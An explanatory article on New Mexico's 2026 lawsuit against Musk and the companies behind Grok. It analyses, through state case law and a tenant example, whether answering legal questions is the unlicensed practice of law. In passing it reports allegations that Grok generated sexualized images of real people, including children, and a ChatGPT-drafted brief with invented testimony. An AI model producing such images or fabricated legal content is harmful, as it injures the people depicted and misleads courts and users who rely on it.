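# New Mexico's claim that Grok gave legal advice without a license

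## The lawsuit, its claim about legal advice, and the criticism

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. People use it to ask questions, write text, and make or alter pictures, either on the social network X, which Musk also controls, or through Grok's own app and website. On 1 December 2026, the State of New Mexico sued Musk and the companies behind Grok. Most of the suit concerns sexual images, some of them of real children, but in one of its six claims the state alleges that Grok practices law and medicine without a license.

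The legal half of that claim rests on long-standing state rules that reserve certain work for licensed lawyers. Anyone else who does that work engages in the unauthorized practice of law. The rules developed around people, such as notaries who draft wills, and New Mexico now wants to apply them to software that answers anyone's questions. Two days after the filing, the website Reclaim The Net objected that this theory would make it a crime to answer people's questions about their own rights without a license.

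### What New Mexico filed

*New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026), published the day of the filing, reports that Attorney General Raúl Torrez, who heads the New Mexico Department of Justice, filed an 83-page complaint. He filed it in the First Judicial District Court in Santa Fe, and *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the case number as D-101-CV-2026-03299. The complaint opens a civil lawsuit, and its allegations are so far unproven. No court has ruled on them.

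Reports disagree about whom the state sued. Bot Mutiny names X Corp., xAI and Musk. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) adds SpaceX. The Korean reporter 송 (2026), in *뉴멕시코주, 83쪽 소장으로 머스크·xAI 제소…그록 성적 이미지 책임 묻는다*, gives the fullest list, taken from the complaint: Musk personally, X.AI Corp., X Corp., X Payments LLC, Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX's formal name) and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. Faisal (2026), in *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*, names the same six. This list is more reliable than Bot Mutiny's, since Bot Mutiny says it had seen only parts of the complaint.

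Some of the confusion comes from a name change. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that the company that built Grok is now a subsidiary of SpaceX and has rebranded from xAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. Most reporters still write "xAI". According to 송, the state alleges that the defendants acted as a single integrated business in developing, distributing and making money from Grok. If the court agrees, the state will have much less to prove about which company did what.

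Faisal lists the six claims:

- violations of the Unfair Practices Act, New Mexico's consumer-protection statute;
- unconscionable trade practices, which means, roughly, taking grossly unfair advantage of customers;
- unfair collection and exploitation of children's data;
- unauthorized practice of law and medicine;
- unjust enrichment, or keeping gains that it would be unfair to keep;
- public nuisance, a claim against conduct that harms the public at large.

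The state wants a jury trial and a permanent ban on the practices it describes. It also wants the companies to surrender their profits from those practices, take steps to end the nuisance, and pay a civil penalty of $5,000 for each willful violation of the Unfair Practices Act. A civil penalty does not require a criminal conviction.

A penalty of $5,000 per violation is small for companies of this size, but the number of violations can be large. In March 2026 a Santa Fe jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had violated the Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times, and Fortune (2026) put the resulting penalty at $375 million. The reports on the Grok suit tie the $5,000 to that Act and not to the licensing rules, so it is unclear whether the claim about law and medicine would increase the penalty, and the ban matters more for that claim than the money does.

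The main allegations concern images. Torrez alleges that Grok produced dozens of sexualized images of adult and underage New Mexicans without their consent, and that managers ignored repeated warnings from employees, testers and users. The state blames deliberate decisions about design and operation, not users who got around the safeguards. It cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days around New Year 2026, about 23,000 of them depicting children. 송 notes that the complaint does not identify the New Mexico children or give their number.

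New Mexico had already complained to xAI about the images in January 2026, when it joined more than 30 other states and territories in a letter to the company. The Illinois Attorney General, who also signed it, described the letter as a demand to know how xAI would stop Grok from making such pictures and get rid of the existing ones. Virginia and Oregon then sued on 23 November 2026 under their consumer-protection laws, accusing Musk's companies of launching Grok without proper safeguards and misleading the public about them. Neither Rankin nor Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, mentions a claim about legal or medical advice in those two suits, so New Mexico seems to have added the claim itself.

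### The claim about law and medicine

The state argues that Grok practices law and medicine by answering users' legal and medical questions, though it has no license for either and lacks the competency and reliability the work demands. The state also says Grok has largely dropped the disclaimers telling users that it is not a lawyer or a doctor. It asks the court to stop Grok from practicing either profession.

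Grok's lack of a license is the only one of these points that is beyond dispute. The argument will be over whether answering questions counts as practicing law, which depends on how New Mexico defines the practice of law, and over whether the software, the company or no one is practicing it.

The licensing claim does not depend on the quality of the advice, so the state could in principle win it against a chatbot that was always right. The allegation that Grok is unreliable gives the court a reason to care, and it probably helps the consumer-protection claims, since a company that presents an unreliable product as dependable may be deceiving its customers.

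The disclaimers bear on what users believe they are getting. Lawyers speak of "holding out" when someone presents themselves to the public as a lawyer or as qualified to give legal services. A chatbot that attaches a warning to every legal answer is hard to accuse of that. Once the warnings go, the accusation gets easier, though silence about not being a lawyer is still some way from claiming to be one. (How much notice users take of such warnings is an empirical question.)

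Press coverage so far includes no sample conversation showing the alleged legal advice, though it gives many examples of the image requests. 송 describes screenshots in the complaint of users asking Grok to sexualize photographs from X, and MadRobot quotes one such request. Neither Bot Mutiny nor The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026) mentions the licensing claim, and Faisal mentions it only in a phrase within a list.

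An example would help, because "answering legal questions" can mean giving legal information or giving legal advice. If someone asks Grok how much notice a landlord must give before an eviction, a reply that states the general rule is legal information. If a tenant pastes in the landlord's letter and asks whether to move out, a reply that applies the law to that letter and tells the tenant what to do is legal advice. A chatbot can move from one to the other within a single conversation, and without transcripts nobody can tell whether the state means information, advice, or both.

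The idea of such a claim against Grok is at least two years old. Sparks (2024) warned of it in *Musk's Grok AI Faces Risks Over Unlicensed Medical and Legal Claims*, after Musk posted an invitation for X's users to submit X-rays, MRI scans and other medical images to Grok. Musk called the results "already quite accurate" and said the ability to analyze legal documents was coming. The post had at least 41 million views by the time Sparks wrote, and the replies suggested many people had submitted images.

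Sparks thought the medical case was fairly strong under the law of Texas, where the company was moving its headquarters. The statute applies to someone who diagnoses or treats a condition and either publicly claims to be a physician or charges for the service, directly or indirectly. Musk had never called Grok a doctor, but only paying subscribers could use it then, so Sparks thought the company was charging for diagnosis.

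The legal case was weaker. The document feature did not exist yet, and Sparks relied on an American Bar Association model rule that bars lawyers from practicing where a non-lawyer controls their professional judgment. Sparks admits that Grok is "obviously not a lawyer", so the rule applies to it only by analogy.

Little of this applies in New Mexico. A Texas definition does not bind a New Mexico court, and the point about payment is weaker now that Grok also has non-paying users. Musk's posts may be more useful to the state than Sparks's statutes. In them, Grok's owner recommends it for work that people normally take to a professional, which makes it harder to argue that users came up with the idea on their own.

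### Who licenses lawyers, and why

The New Mexico Supreme Court and its licensing body decide who may practice law in the state. An applicant normally needs a law degree, must pass the bar examination, and must have a clean enough record to satisfy the examiners about character. KUNM's *MON* (2026) reported that the US Justice Department sued the court and the licensing body in June 2026, accusing them of unlawfully refusing licenses to the spouses of transferred military servicemembers.

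The usual argument for licensing is that clients can't judge the advice they get. Someone who is given the wrong filing deadline finds out only when the court throws the case out. Screening advisers beforehand is meant to make that rarer. New Mexico's legislature applied this reasoning to doctors. The *Medical Practice Act*, as printed in New Mexico Statutes Annotated (2023), gives its purpose as protecting the public from the "improper, unprofessional, incompetent and unlawful practice of medicine". The argument for licensing lawyers is much the same, except that bad legal work also wastes judges' and opponents' time. Critics reply that licensing keeps prices up by keeping competitors out, and that it does little for people who could never afford a lawyer.

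A law license does not guarantee good work. In 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court held Stephen Aarons, a licensed criminal defense attorney, in contempt over a brief he had used ChatGPT to prepare for the appeal of a murder conviction. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that the brief contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, attributed false testimony to real people, and misrepresented two of the court's own decisions. Aarons admitted signing and filing it without checking the facts or the law. The court also referred the matter to the Disciplinary Board and imposed a $5,000 fine, which Law360's *New Mexico Atty Hit With $5K Fine For Bot-Tainted Brief* confirms.

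Because a licensed lawyer filed the false brief, the court had a named person who had a duty to check the work and a career to lose. If a New Mexican relies on an equally false answer from Grok in a dispute with a landlord, no disciplinary board has power over whoever produced it. That difference is the best reason to treat the missing license as more than a formality. But the false brief still reached the court, which shows that a license protects clients only if the lawyer checks the work.

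### A civil suit, not a prosecution

Torrez has filed a civil suit rather than criminal charges. As the plaintiff, New Mexico normally needs to show only that its account is more likely true than not, whereas a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. If a jury in Santa Fe finds for the state, New Mexico can win money and court orders, but the verdict can't convict anyone or send them to prison.

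An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a company that disobeys one risks being held in contempt of court. A separate statute determines whether unlicensed practice is also a crime in New Mexico, and for whom, but this suit does not depend on that statute.

The state also sues on its own behalf. The New Mexico Department of Justice tells consumers that its Consumer Protection Division "represents only the State's interests, and not those of individuals wronged". Someone who lost a case after following Grok's advice is not a party to this suit and would have to bring their own.

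The Meta case gives some idea of how the proceedings could go. A jury decided the claims under the Unfair Practices Act, and Judge Bryan Biedscheid then ruled without a jury on public nuisance, according to a presentation by the New Mexico Department of Justice. The department's outline of the two phases contains no claim about practicing a profession without a license. The verdict against Meta therefore shows that a Santa Fe jury is willing to impose very large penalties on a technology company, but it gives almost no indication of how a judge will respond to the argument about legal advice.

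### What the defendants have said

Bot Mutiny found no public response from the defendants as of 3 December 2026, which is unremarkable two days after the filing. Faisal notes that Musk, xAI and SpaceX had not commented in the first reports.

SpaceXSI and Musk have defended Grok against the image allegations before. When Virginia and Oregon sued in November, SpaceXSI called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and blamed people who broke its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company also said in the statement, quoted by Silverman, that it screens every prompt before Grok generates an image and checks every output. According to The Express Tribune, Musk had said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok, and that it was programmed to obey local law and refuse illegal requests.

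Neither statement mentions legal or medical advice. The suggested defense, that users who abuse the tool are at fault, does not obviously apply to such advice, since a tenant who asks Grok about an eviction notice is not abusing it.

### Reclaim The Net's objection

The sharpest criticism of the licensing claim came from Dan Frieth, writing on 3 December 2026 for Reclaim The Net, a site that campaigns against online censorship and surveillance. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the objection is short:

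1. New Mexico is treating an answer to a question about your rights as the practice of law.
2. Practicing law without a license is a crime.
3. So only someone with a license may answer a question about your rights.

The argument is valid, so if its premises are true without exceptions, its conclusion is too. That conclusion would also apply to a friend who has been through a divorce, a union representative and the author of a self-help book. Whether the premises are true depends on New Mexico law. The first premise depends on how much the state's theory covers, particularly whether it includes general statements of the law or only advice on one person's situation. The second depends on what the criminal statute forbids and to whom it applies.

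Frieth makes the point about crime in the article's subheading. In the body, Frieth mostly argues that the law should not make companies liable for what people do with their tools. Frieth predicts that companies facing such liability will restrict far more than they need to and will start checking who their users are.

Either argument could be right without the other. The misuse argument fits the images, where a user asks for a picture that nobody should make, though it conflicts with the state's contention that the company's own design choices caused the harm. It fits the claim about legal advice poorly, because there the state objects to Grok's ordinary use. The prediction about identity checks is also more relevant to the rest of the suit, in which the state faults Grok and X for having no effective way to verify users' ages.

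The prediction of over-restriction does apply here. A company that cannot tell which legal answers will get it into trouble can easily have its chatbot decline all legal questions. It could do that before any court rules, and many people would lose answers that no court would have objected to.

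## What counts as practicing law in New Mexico

The first premise of Frieth's objection is that the state treats an answer about your rights as the practice of law. That is not easy to check, because New Mexico has no definition of practicing law. The limits have to be worked out from two decisions of the 1970s, one about a debt collector and the other about a title insurance company. Neither involved software, but they settle more of the dispute over Grok than one might expect.

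### Who decides, and why there is no definition

The New Mexico Supreme Court holds that the state constitution, by giving judicial power to the courts, also gives them the power to define and regulate the practice of law. The court's *Rules Governing the Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2013) set out procedures for dealing with people who practice without a license, including subpoenas, hearings and deadlines. The rules begin by referring to the court's "jurisdiction to define the practice of law," but they contain no definition.

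The court has declined to define the practice of law since at least 1967, when it ruled against an insurance adjuster whom the bar examiners had refused to admit. It reasoned that the possible situations are endless, so judges should consider each one on its own facts. Michals (1979), in *The Unauthorized Practice of Law in New Mexico*, saw some merit in this because business keeps changing and a fixed definition would not. The drawback is that people launching something new can't find out beforehand whether it is lawful.

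The New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 166* (2005) would have defined practicing law as applying legal principles and judgment to "the circumstances or objectives of another person" when that requires someone with legal training. Its first example was advising another person about their rights or responsibilities. Torrez would have a much easier case if the bill had become law. But the New Mexico Legislature's *Section 36-2-27* (2019), which the bill would have replaced, still had its 1999 wording in 2019, and the Supreme Court quoted the same wording in 2024.

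The main prohibition is the court's own. Rule 24-101(A), in the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Rules Governing the New Mexico Bar*, bars everyone except active members of the State Bar from practicing law "in this state" or presenting themselves as able to, unless another of the court's rules allows it. The court last amended the rule at the end of 2023, but only to change who counts as a young lawyer for one of the State Bar's divisions. The prohibition isn't confined to courtrooms, so advice across a kitchen table could break it, and it has no exception for unpaid work. (Section 36-2-27 has different wording, which matters mostly for whether unlicensed practice is a crime.)

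The New Mexico Supreme Court applied the rule in October 2024, in *Salas v. Guadalupe Credit Union*. The credit union had sued its own members over debts and sent employees without law licenses to handle the cases. It argued that it was only representing itself. Taking the members' allegations as true, the court disagreed, because a corporation must appear through a licensed lawyer unless the court's rules provide otherwise. The court also let the members sue, both for the unauthorized practice and under the Unfair Practices Act, even though they had been the credit union's opponents, not its clients.

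That helps Torrez a little, since he has brought the same two kinds of claim against the companies behind Grok. But the credit union's employees did their work in court. For advice given elsewhere, the two decisions from the 1970s, which the court cited in *Salas*, are still the most relevant.

### The debt collector: Norvell

The earlier decision, *State ex rel. Norvell v. Credit Bureau of Albuquerque, Inc.* (1973), began with Eva Sanchez, who complained that the Credit Bureau of Albuquerque had sued and garnished her while illegally practicing law. Other people in her position brought similar suits, and the state joined in. Justice Stephenson wrote the opinion.

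The Credit Bureau was a licensed collection agency that collected unpaid debts for a share of what it recovered. If its letters to a debtor failed, it had the creditor sign the claim over to it, for no money, so that it could sue in its own name. In the lowest courts, its employees sometimes handled the whole case. The collection manager presented the case and questioned the witnesses when a debtor appeared without a lawyer, but the agency sent a lawyer if the debtor had one. The employees also prepared a form for the debtor to answer the lawsuit, and they routinely crossed out the section for demanding a jury until the agency's own lawyers learned of it.

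The court decided that signing the claims over was a pretext and that the agency was really selling legal services to creditors. It upheld an injunction against regularly preparing court papers or appearing in court for others. It also went further than the trial judge, holding that the agency couldn't fix the problem by using its own lawyers from the start, because it would still solicit the business, control the lawsuits and charge for them.

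Stephenson repeated that the court would not define the practice of law, but listed six signs of it:

1. representing parties before courts or administrative bodies;
2. preparing pleadings, the papers in which each side states its case, and other papers for a lawsuit;
3. managing a lawsuit;
4. giving legal advice and counsel;
5. providing a service that requires legal knowledge or skill;
6. preparing contracts and other documents that secure legal rights.

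New Mexico's claim against Grok depends on the fourth sign. But the list has no exceptions, and Michals called it too inclusive to be of any use in analysis. Applied strictly, it would cover an accountant who prepares a tax return, a bank that makes a loan, and a businessman who draws up a sales contract. The fifth sign is the broadest, since even a reporter who covers the courts needs legal knowledge. Stephenson presented the six signs as evidence of legal practice but still expected judges to look at the facts of each case.

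A smaller ruling at the end of the opinion is more relevant to chatbots. The state had also complained about the agency's letters, in which unlicensed employees told debtors what a court judgment would do to them. Although each letter concerned a particular person's debt, the court held that the letters were not legal advice, because the agency was writing to its adversaries and not to its customers. So for this court, whether something is legal advice depends partly on the relationship between the person who gives it and the person who gets it. This reasoning hurts xAI's case, because someone who types a question into Grok expects help and is much more like a customer than an adversary.

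Stephenson conceded in the opinion, with some unease, that the legal profession had "largely priced itself out of the market" for small debts and that the ruling took away a cheaper way to collect them. Few lawyers today would take a dispute over a few hundred dollars, which is one reason people ask chatbots about such disputes.

### The title company: Guardian Abstract

Justice Easley came closer to a test in *State Bar of New Mexico v. Guardian Abstract and Title Co* (1978). Guardian Abstract insured land titles in San Juan County and handled closings, the meetings where the parties to a sale or loan sign the deed, the mortgage and other documents. Its employees, who were not lawyers, filled in the blanks on printed forms. The State Bar, the county bar and three lawyers sued to stop them, and the trial judge banned both the form-filling and any legal advice that went with it. The Supreme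 Court allowed the form-filling but upheld the ban on advice.

Easley called defining the practice of law an extremely difficult task and found it unnecessary, and then adopted a test from a 1951 Minnesota case. A layman practices law when all of the following are true:

- the layman does the work regularly, as a sideline to some other business;
- the work resolves a legal question for another person, at that person's request;
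- the layman does it "for a consideration", meaning for something of value in return;
- the layman either gives advice or acts on the other person's behalf;
- the question is "difficult or doubtful" enough that protecting the public reasonably calls for a trained legal mind.

The test depends mostly on the difficulty requirement. Difficulty is measured for a reasonably intelligent layman who is reasonably familiar with similar transactions, so a question can be difficult enough even if a lawyer would find it trivial. Michals objected that this is unfair to experienced non-lawyers. Someone who closes land sales every day may know that area of law as well as any attorney, but the test doesn't take that knowledge into account. It wouldn't take a chatbot's legal knowledge into account either.

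Under the test, the title company's employees could fill in blanks on forms that lawyers had drafted, as long as the information to insert was common knowledge. They couldn't choose between forms, explain the legal effect of signing one, or charge separately for filling one in. The court also barred laymen from describing themselves as experts or consultants in the field.

The closest thing New Mexico has to a precedent about a chatbot is Easley's holding on title company employees. They are practicing law when they talk to the parties, gather more facts about the parties' personal and property affairs than the form requires, and use those facts for "advising the parties of their rights" and of what to do about them.

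The court allowed the form-filling because it was good for the public. Title companies handled about ninety percent of the county's real estate loan closings and had done so for around twenty years. Nobody offered convincing evidence of harm. Using lawyers slowed closings and cost customers a good deal more. The bar had also known about the practice for sixteen years without going to court, and Easley reasoned that lawyers would have acted sooner if people were getting hurt. Easley wrote that the test should not burden the public with "impractical and technical restrictions".

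xAI can use some of this, since Grok is certainly quicker and cheaper than a lawyer. But it can't point to twenty quiet years, and the absence of complaints about a closing in San Juan County tells a judge more than the absence of complaints about a chatbot, whose users may never learn that an answer was wrong. Michals would add that some harm isn't enough to condemn a service, because lawyers also make mistakes, so the fair question is whether people do worse than they would if only lawyers could help them. For a tenant who was never going to hire a lawyer, the alternative to Grok may be no help at all.

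But the state doesn't have to prove that kind of harm to get an injunction. Courts normally require a threat of irreparable injury first, but Easley dropped that requirement for suits on the public's behalf against people practicing without a license. The plaintiffs then were bar associations and lawyers, and the New Mexico Legislature's *2011 New Mexico Statutes* (2011) also let the attorney general bring such suits.

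### Legal information and legal advice

The distinction between legal information and legal advice fits both opinions reasonably well, though neither uses those terms. A general statement of the law doesn't resolve any particular person's question, whereas the title company's employees were not supposed to apply the law to a customer's facts.

It works less well for general statements that someone is about to act on. Guardian Abstract's customers sometimes signed joint-tenancy deeds, under which two people own a property together. The company said its employees gave no advice about these deeds. If a customer asked, they said only that when one owner dies the other takes the property, or they pointed to the definition in the statute.

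The court held that advice about the legal effect of signing a joint-tenancy deed is the practice of law, even though the answer is the same for every customer and so looks like information. Easley didn't rule on the company's one-sentence version, and the trial judge had found that the employees went further than that. But if explaining what a deed does counts as advice, a very short explanation might count too.

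Being strict is sensible because a correct statement of the law can still harm someone if nobody asks about her circumstances. Suppose a widow is remarrying and wants her children to eventually inherit her house. If she is told, correctly, that the surviving owner takes the property, she may think only of her new husband's security and sign a deed adding him as an owner. If she dies first, the house is his, and her children may get nothing.

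Chatbots make this problem more common. A user can ask whether "a landlord" may charge for an eight-year-old carpet when she means her own carpet, and Grok would give the same reply to a curious law student. The wording of an answer is therefore a poor guide to whether it is advice. A judge would learn more from the rest of the conversation, particularly what the user had said about her situation and what she was about to do.

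### A tenant asks Grok about her deposit

Suppose a tenant in Albuquerque has moved out of her apartment, and her landlord has kept part of her deposit. She asks Grok four things in turn:

1. How long does a landlord in New Mexico have to return a deposit?
2. Mine kept $900 for worn carpet. Can he do that?
3. What should I sue him for?
4. Can you write the court papers for me?

Leave aside for now whether software, or the company that runs it, can practice law at all.

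The answer to her question about the deadline is a number of days. This is legal information that anyone who has rented before can understand, so it isn't difficult or doubtful in Easley's sense. Stephenson's fifth sign, read literally, fits because the answer requires knowledge of a statute. But read that way, it also fits a newspaper column on tenants' rights, and a New Mexico judge seems very unlikely to read it that broadly after *Guardian Abstract*.

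If she adds the date she moved out and Grok works out when the money is due, it has applied the law to her facts, which is legal advice. But the question is no harder than before, so the answer should still be lawful. This means that in New Mexico, some legal advice doesn't count as practicing law. It would be different if she had handed back the keys a week after the lease ended and the two dates led to different deadlines. Someone would then have to decide which date counts, and most tenants wouldn't know.

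The carpet is a harder case because whether the landlord may keep the $900 depends on whether the carpet shows damage or ordinary wear, how old it was, and perhaps on the lease. Suppose Grok asks about all of this, looks at her photographs, and tells her that the landlord owes her the full amount. It has then gathered facts about her affairs and used them to advise her of her rights, which is almost exactly what Easley held a title company's employees may not do.

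xAI could reply that the question is easy by the layman's yardstick, since plenty of tenants know that a landlord shouldn't bill them for ordinary wear. That might work for a carpet that is simply old. It works less well for an eight-year-old carpet with a burn by the door, where the tenant probably owes something and an experienced renter would struggle to say how much. Easley's holding on advising people of their rights also doesn't repeat the requirement that the question be difficult. The natural reading is that the requirement still applies, because it is part of the test that the court had just adopted, but a prosecutor of this claim would argue otherwise.

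Grok could give her a safer answer by explaining how the law distinguishes damage from wear and leaving her to judge her own carpet. She would get less help, and if she judged badly, she would be no better off than if Grok had made the same mistake.

The state's case is strongest when she asks what to sue for. She may have a claim under the lease, the landlord-tenant statute, or both, and each claim may need different proof. If she leaves one out, she may lose it for good, because courts usually refuse to hear the same dispute twice. Easley treated choosing between two printed deeds as an exercise of legal judgment, and choosing between two legal claims surely needs more of it. This is also advice on what action to take, and few laymen could give it with confidence, even if they have rented many apartments.

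*Norvell* is directly relevant to drafting the court papers, because preparing pleadings is the second of Stephenson's signs of practicing law and the injunction in that case covered it. The trial judge accepted that a non-lawyer might help someone conducting her own case, but only in an isolated instance and with the court's permission. Grok has no such permission and would draft papers for anyone who asked.

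The exception for forms could still protect part of this work. If the court supplies a standard complaint form, and Grok only copies in her name, the landlord's address and the sum of $900, it is doing roughly what Guardian Abstract's employees did. Easley limited that decision to its facts, which involved deeds and mortgages, so extending it to court forms would be a new step. Filling in the box for explaining why the landlord owes her money is different, because it requires deciding which facts are legally important, and that isn't common knowledge. The crossed-out jury demands in Albuquerque show that someone can lose a right when the wrong person completes even a printed form.

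None of this puts the tenant at fault. Stephenson took care not to suggest that people who conduct their own cases are practicing law unlawfully, and the tenant may file a paper that Grok helped her write. The state's complaint is against whoever supplied the help.

### Whether a free answer counts

Easley's test includes the words "for a consideration", but many people use Grok without paying. If payment is a strict requirement, xAI could defeat a large part of the claim by pointing to its free users.

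The wording of Easley's test doesn't strictly make payment a requirement. Under that test, a layman practices law "whenever" the listed conditions hold, "but only if" the question is difficult. Difficulty is therefore necessary, while payment is one of several conditions that are sufficient together. The test leaves open whether someone who meets all the other conditions but isn't paid is practicing law.

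The facts of both cases also count against xAI. Guardian Abstract claimed it charged nothing for the services in dispute, and the court still stopped it from giving advice. In *Norvell*, the court upheld an injunction that applied "irrespective of whether payment or other consideration, direct or indirect, is involved".

Guardian Abstract's help was arguably never free, because its customers were buying title insurance. Michals argued that title companies prepare documents to get people to buy their policies, so they always receive something in return, even if indirectly. The same reasoning applies to Grok. Subscribers pay for access, even if nobody bills them separately for legal answers. Free users on X see ads, supply conversations that are useful to the company, and sometimes subscribe later.

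A New Mexico attorney general took a similar view of payment in a 1960 opinion, excerpted in the notes to Section 36-2-27. It describes practicing law as something people do "usually for the purpose of gaining a livelihood, or at least for gain". A company that gives away answers to attract subscribers is acting for gain. The opinion carries limited weight, though. The Supreme Court was not persuaded by a 1969 attorney general's opinion that the Credit Bureau had relied on.

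Michals would have dropped the question of payment. If a job needs a lawyer, nobody else should do it, even for free, and if it doesn't, non-lawyers should be able to charge what they like. That seems right for the tenant, because bad advice about her deposit hurts her just as much when it's free. The one use of payment is to help separate businesses from neighbors and relatives, but the requirement that the layman do the work regularly already separates most of them.

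A New Mexico court would probably treat Grok's free answers like its paid ones. That would extend the two cases, since neither involved a service that some people use for free.

### Which answers the state's theory reaches

The state alleges that Grok answered users' legal questions. Read literally, that allegation covers even the answer about the deposit deadline, so the claim goes further than New Mexico law does. Under *Guardian Abstract*, laymen may answer easy legal questions, and the court has warned against restrictions that do not benefit the public. The claim has much better support if the state means answers like those about the carpet, the choice of claim and the court papers.

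Frieth's first premise is therefore only partly true, because Grok can lawfully tell people what the law is and can probably do simple calculations with it. But the premise is truer than a defender of the lawsuit might like. Most people who ask about their rights want an answer about their own case, such as whether their landlord owes them money, and the two decisions tend to reserve confident answers to such questions for lawyers. Grok can still lawfully make general statements about the law, but users could have found those with a search engine.

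The state also has an argument that doesn't depend on any particular answer from Grok. Rule 24-101 forbids holding oneself out as able to practice law, and Easley extended this to any description that implies "a knowledge of the law". Guardian Abstract could say that it had never advertised legal help. xAI would find that harder to say because of Musk's 2024 post about legal documents, though a product announcement is weak evidence by itself. The post could matter more alongside the missing disclaimers. A judge who accepted the state's argument could restrict how xAI describes Grok without restricting what Grok answers.

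Most of the other people Frieth's conclusion would cover are safe. A friend who has been through a divorce doesn't give legal advice regularly or for anything in return. Someone who writes a self-help book isn't resolving a question at a particular reader's request. A paid union representative who tells members whether their employer could lawfully dismiss them is less secure, because the representative does it regularly, at their request, and often on questions that most of them couldn't answer. House Bill 166 included an exception for labor negotiations and arbitrations, presumably because its definition would otherwise have covered them. Neither *Norvell* nor *Guardian Abstract* contains such an exception, so the representative depends on judges applying the test with common sense and on the kind of tolerance that title companies enjoyed for sixteen years.

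## Whether answering without a license is a crime

Frieth's second premise is that practicing law without a license is a crime. That was true in New Mexico until 2011. Section 36-2-28, a 1925 statute, allowed a fine of up to $500, up to six months in jail, or both. The Legislature repealed it in 2011 and, as the New Mexico Supreme Court explained in *Salas*, replaced the criminal prohibition with a right to sue.

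The premise that practicing without a license is a crime is therefore out of date for law, except that an older statute still declares unlicensed practitioners "guilty of contempt". It is correct for medicine, where doing so is a felony.

The repeal helped individuals much more than companies. A paralegal who gives advice on the side no longer risks six months in jail. xAI could never have been jailed, and a $500 fine would have been trivial for it. The civil penalty that the Legislature created in 2011 is a greater risk to a company with many users than the criminal penalty was, because it is up to $5,000 per violation and the state can win it on a lower standard of proof.

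Other criminal laws can still apply to someone who gives legal advice. For example, taking money by falsely claiming to be a lawyer can be fraud, but that crime requires the lie, so an adviser who is open about having no license doesn't commit it. The New Mexico Supreme Court's 2013 rules on unauthorized practice allow any criminal proceeding "that may otherwise exist" but don't create one.

### What section 36-2-27 forbids

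The loose end is section 36-2-27, which the New Mexico Legislature first passed in 1909 and last amended in 1999. Clause by clause, it provides that:

1. nobody may "practice law in a court of this state, except a magistrate court", without admission to the bar;
2. nobody may "commence, conduct or defend an action or proceeding" without it;
3. nobody without a license may hold themselves out as an attorney, or advertise or display any writing that gives the impression that they are one;
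4. anyone who breaks these rules is guilty of contempt, both of the court where the violation occurred and of the Supreme Court;
5. lawyers from other states may assist local ones.

The exception for magistrate courts, which hear minor cases, has almost no effect. The Supreme Court decided in *Norvell* that the Legislature had no power to let unlicensed people practice law in those courts, and the Court has since used its own rules to eliminate most of what remained of the exception.

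The first two clauses are about lawsuits. When the tenant from Albuquerque asks whether her landlord may keep $900 for worn carpet, Grok isn't practicing in a court, and nobody has started a case. Even if Grok drafts her court papers, she commences the action by filing them. A judge could perhaps read "conduct" to cover someone who directs a lawsuit from behind the scenes, but that would stretch the word.

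The third clause applies outside courts too, so it gives the state a better textual argument. Grok's answers are writing that the company displays to the public, but they must also give the impression that Grok is an attorney. This test is narrower than the Supreme Court's Rule 24-101, under which claiming to be able to practice law is enough. Musk's 2024 post promised that Grok would analyze legal documents, but a reader could believe that without thinking Grok was an attorney. A transcript in which Grok told a user "as your lawyer, I'd advise you to sue" would fit the clause almost perfectly and would be much stronger evidence than the missing disclaimers alone.

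### What a contempt case would take

Courts distinguish civil from criminal contempt by its purpose. Civil contempt is meant to make someone obey an order, so a judge may fine or jail them until they comply. Criminal contempt punishes a past act, and the sentence stands even if the offender later obeys. Because it is a punishment, the accused has most of the protections of a criminal defendant, including the presumption of innocence and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The accuser normally also has to show that the person defied the court willfully.

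The 2013 rules provide only for civil contempt. The Supreme Court may use it against someone who ignores a subpoena, obstructs an investigation, breaks a settlement with the court's disciplinary lawyers, or disobeys an injunction. The penalties include imprisonment, so under these rules a person could be jailed for continuing to answer questions about leases after the court had ordered them to stop, but not merely for having answered one.

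Frieth could argue that section 36-2-27 goes further, since it treats the violation itself as contempt and doesn't require an earlier order. Someone bringing a criminal case on that basis would have to prove that the defendant did one of the things the section lists, and advice given outside court isn't on the list. Persuading a judge to add it would be especially hard in a criminal case, because courts read criminal prohibitions narrowly so that people can know beforehand what will get them punished. New Mexico's refusal to define practicing law makes that even harder to know. A contempt conviction for telling a tenant about her deposit is conceivable but unlikely.

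### Who can sue

The practical threat is a civil suit. New Mexico Statutes' *Section 36-2-28.2* (2011) lets the attorney general, the State Bar or an authorized local bar association sue in the state's name when the suit is in the public interest and they have reason to believe that someone has practiced law without a license. New Mexico Statutes' *§ 36-2-28.2* (2026) shows that the section was still in the code.

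If the state wins, the judge may order the defendant to stop, require it to return customers' money, and impose a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. The state doesn't have to post a bond, the security plaintiffs often provide in case a temporary injunction turns out to be a mistake. The state may also drop the suit in return for a written promise to stop. Anyone who aids or abets unauthorized practice faces up to $1,000 for the first violation and up to $5,000 for each later one.

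The attorney general has sought this penalty before, in a suit that Courthouse News describes as asking for $5,000 per violation from several companies over an alleged foreclosure scheme. According to the state, the companies filed false mortgages on properties and then foreclosed on them in court. Because they were litigating, the wording of section 36-2-27 comes much closer to describing them than it does to describing Grok.

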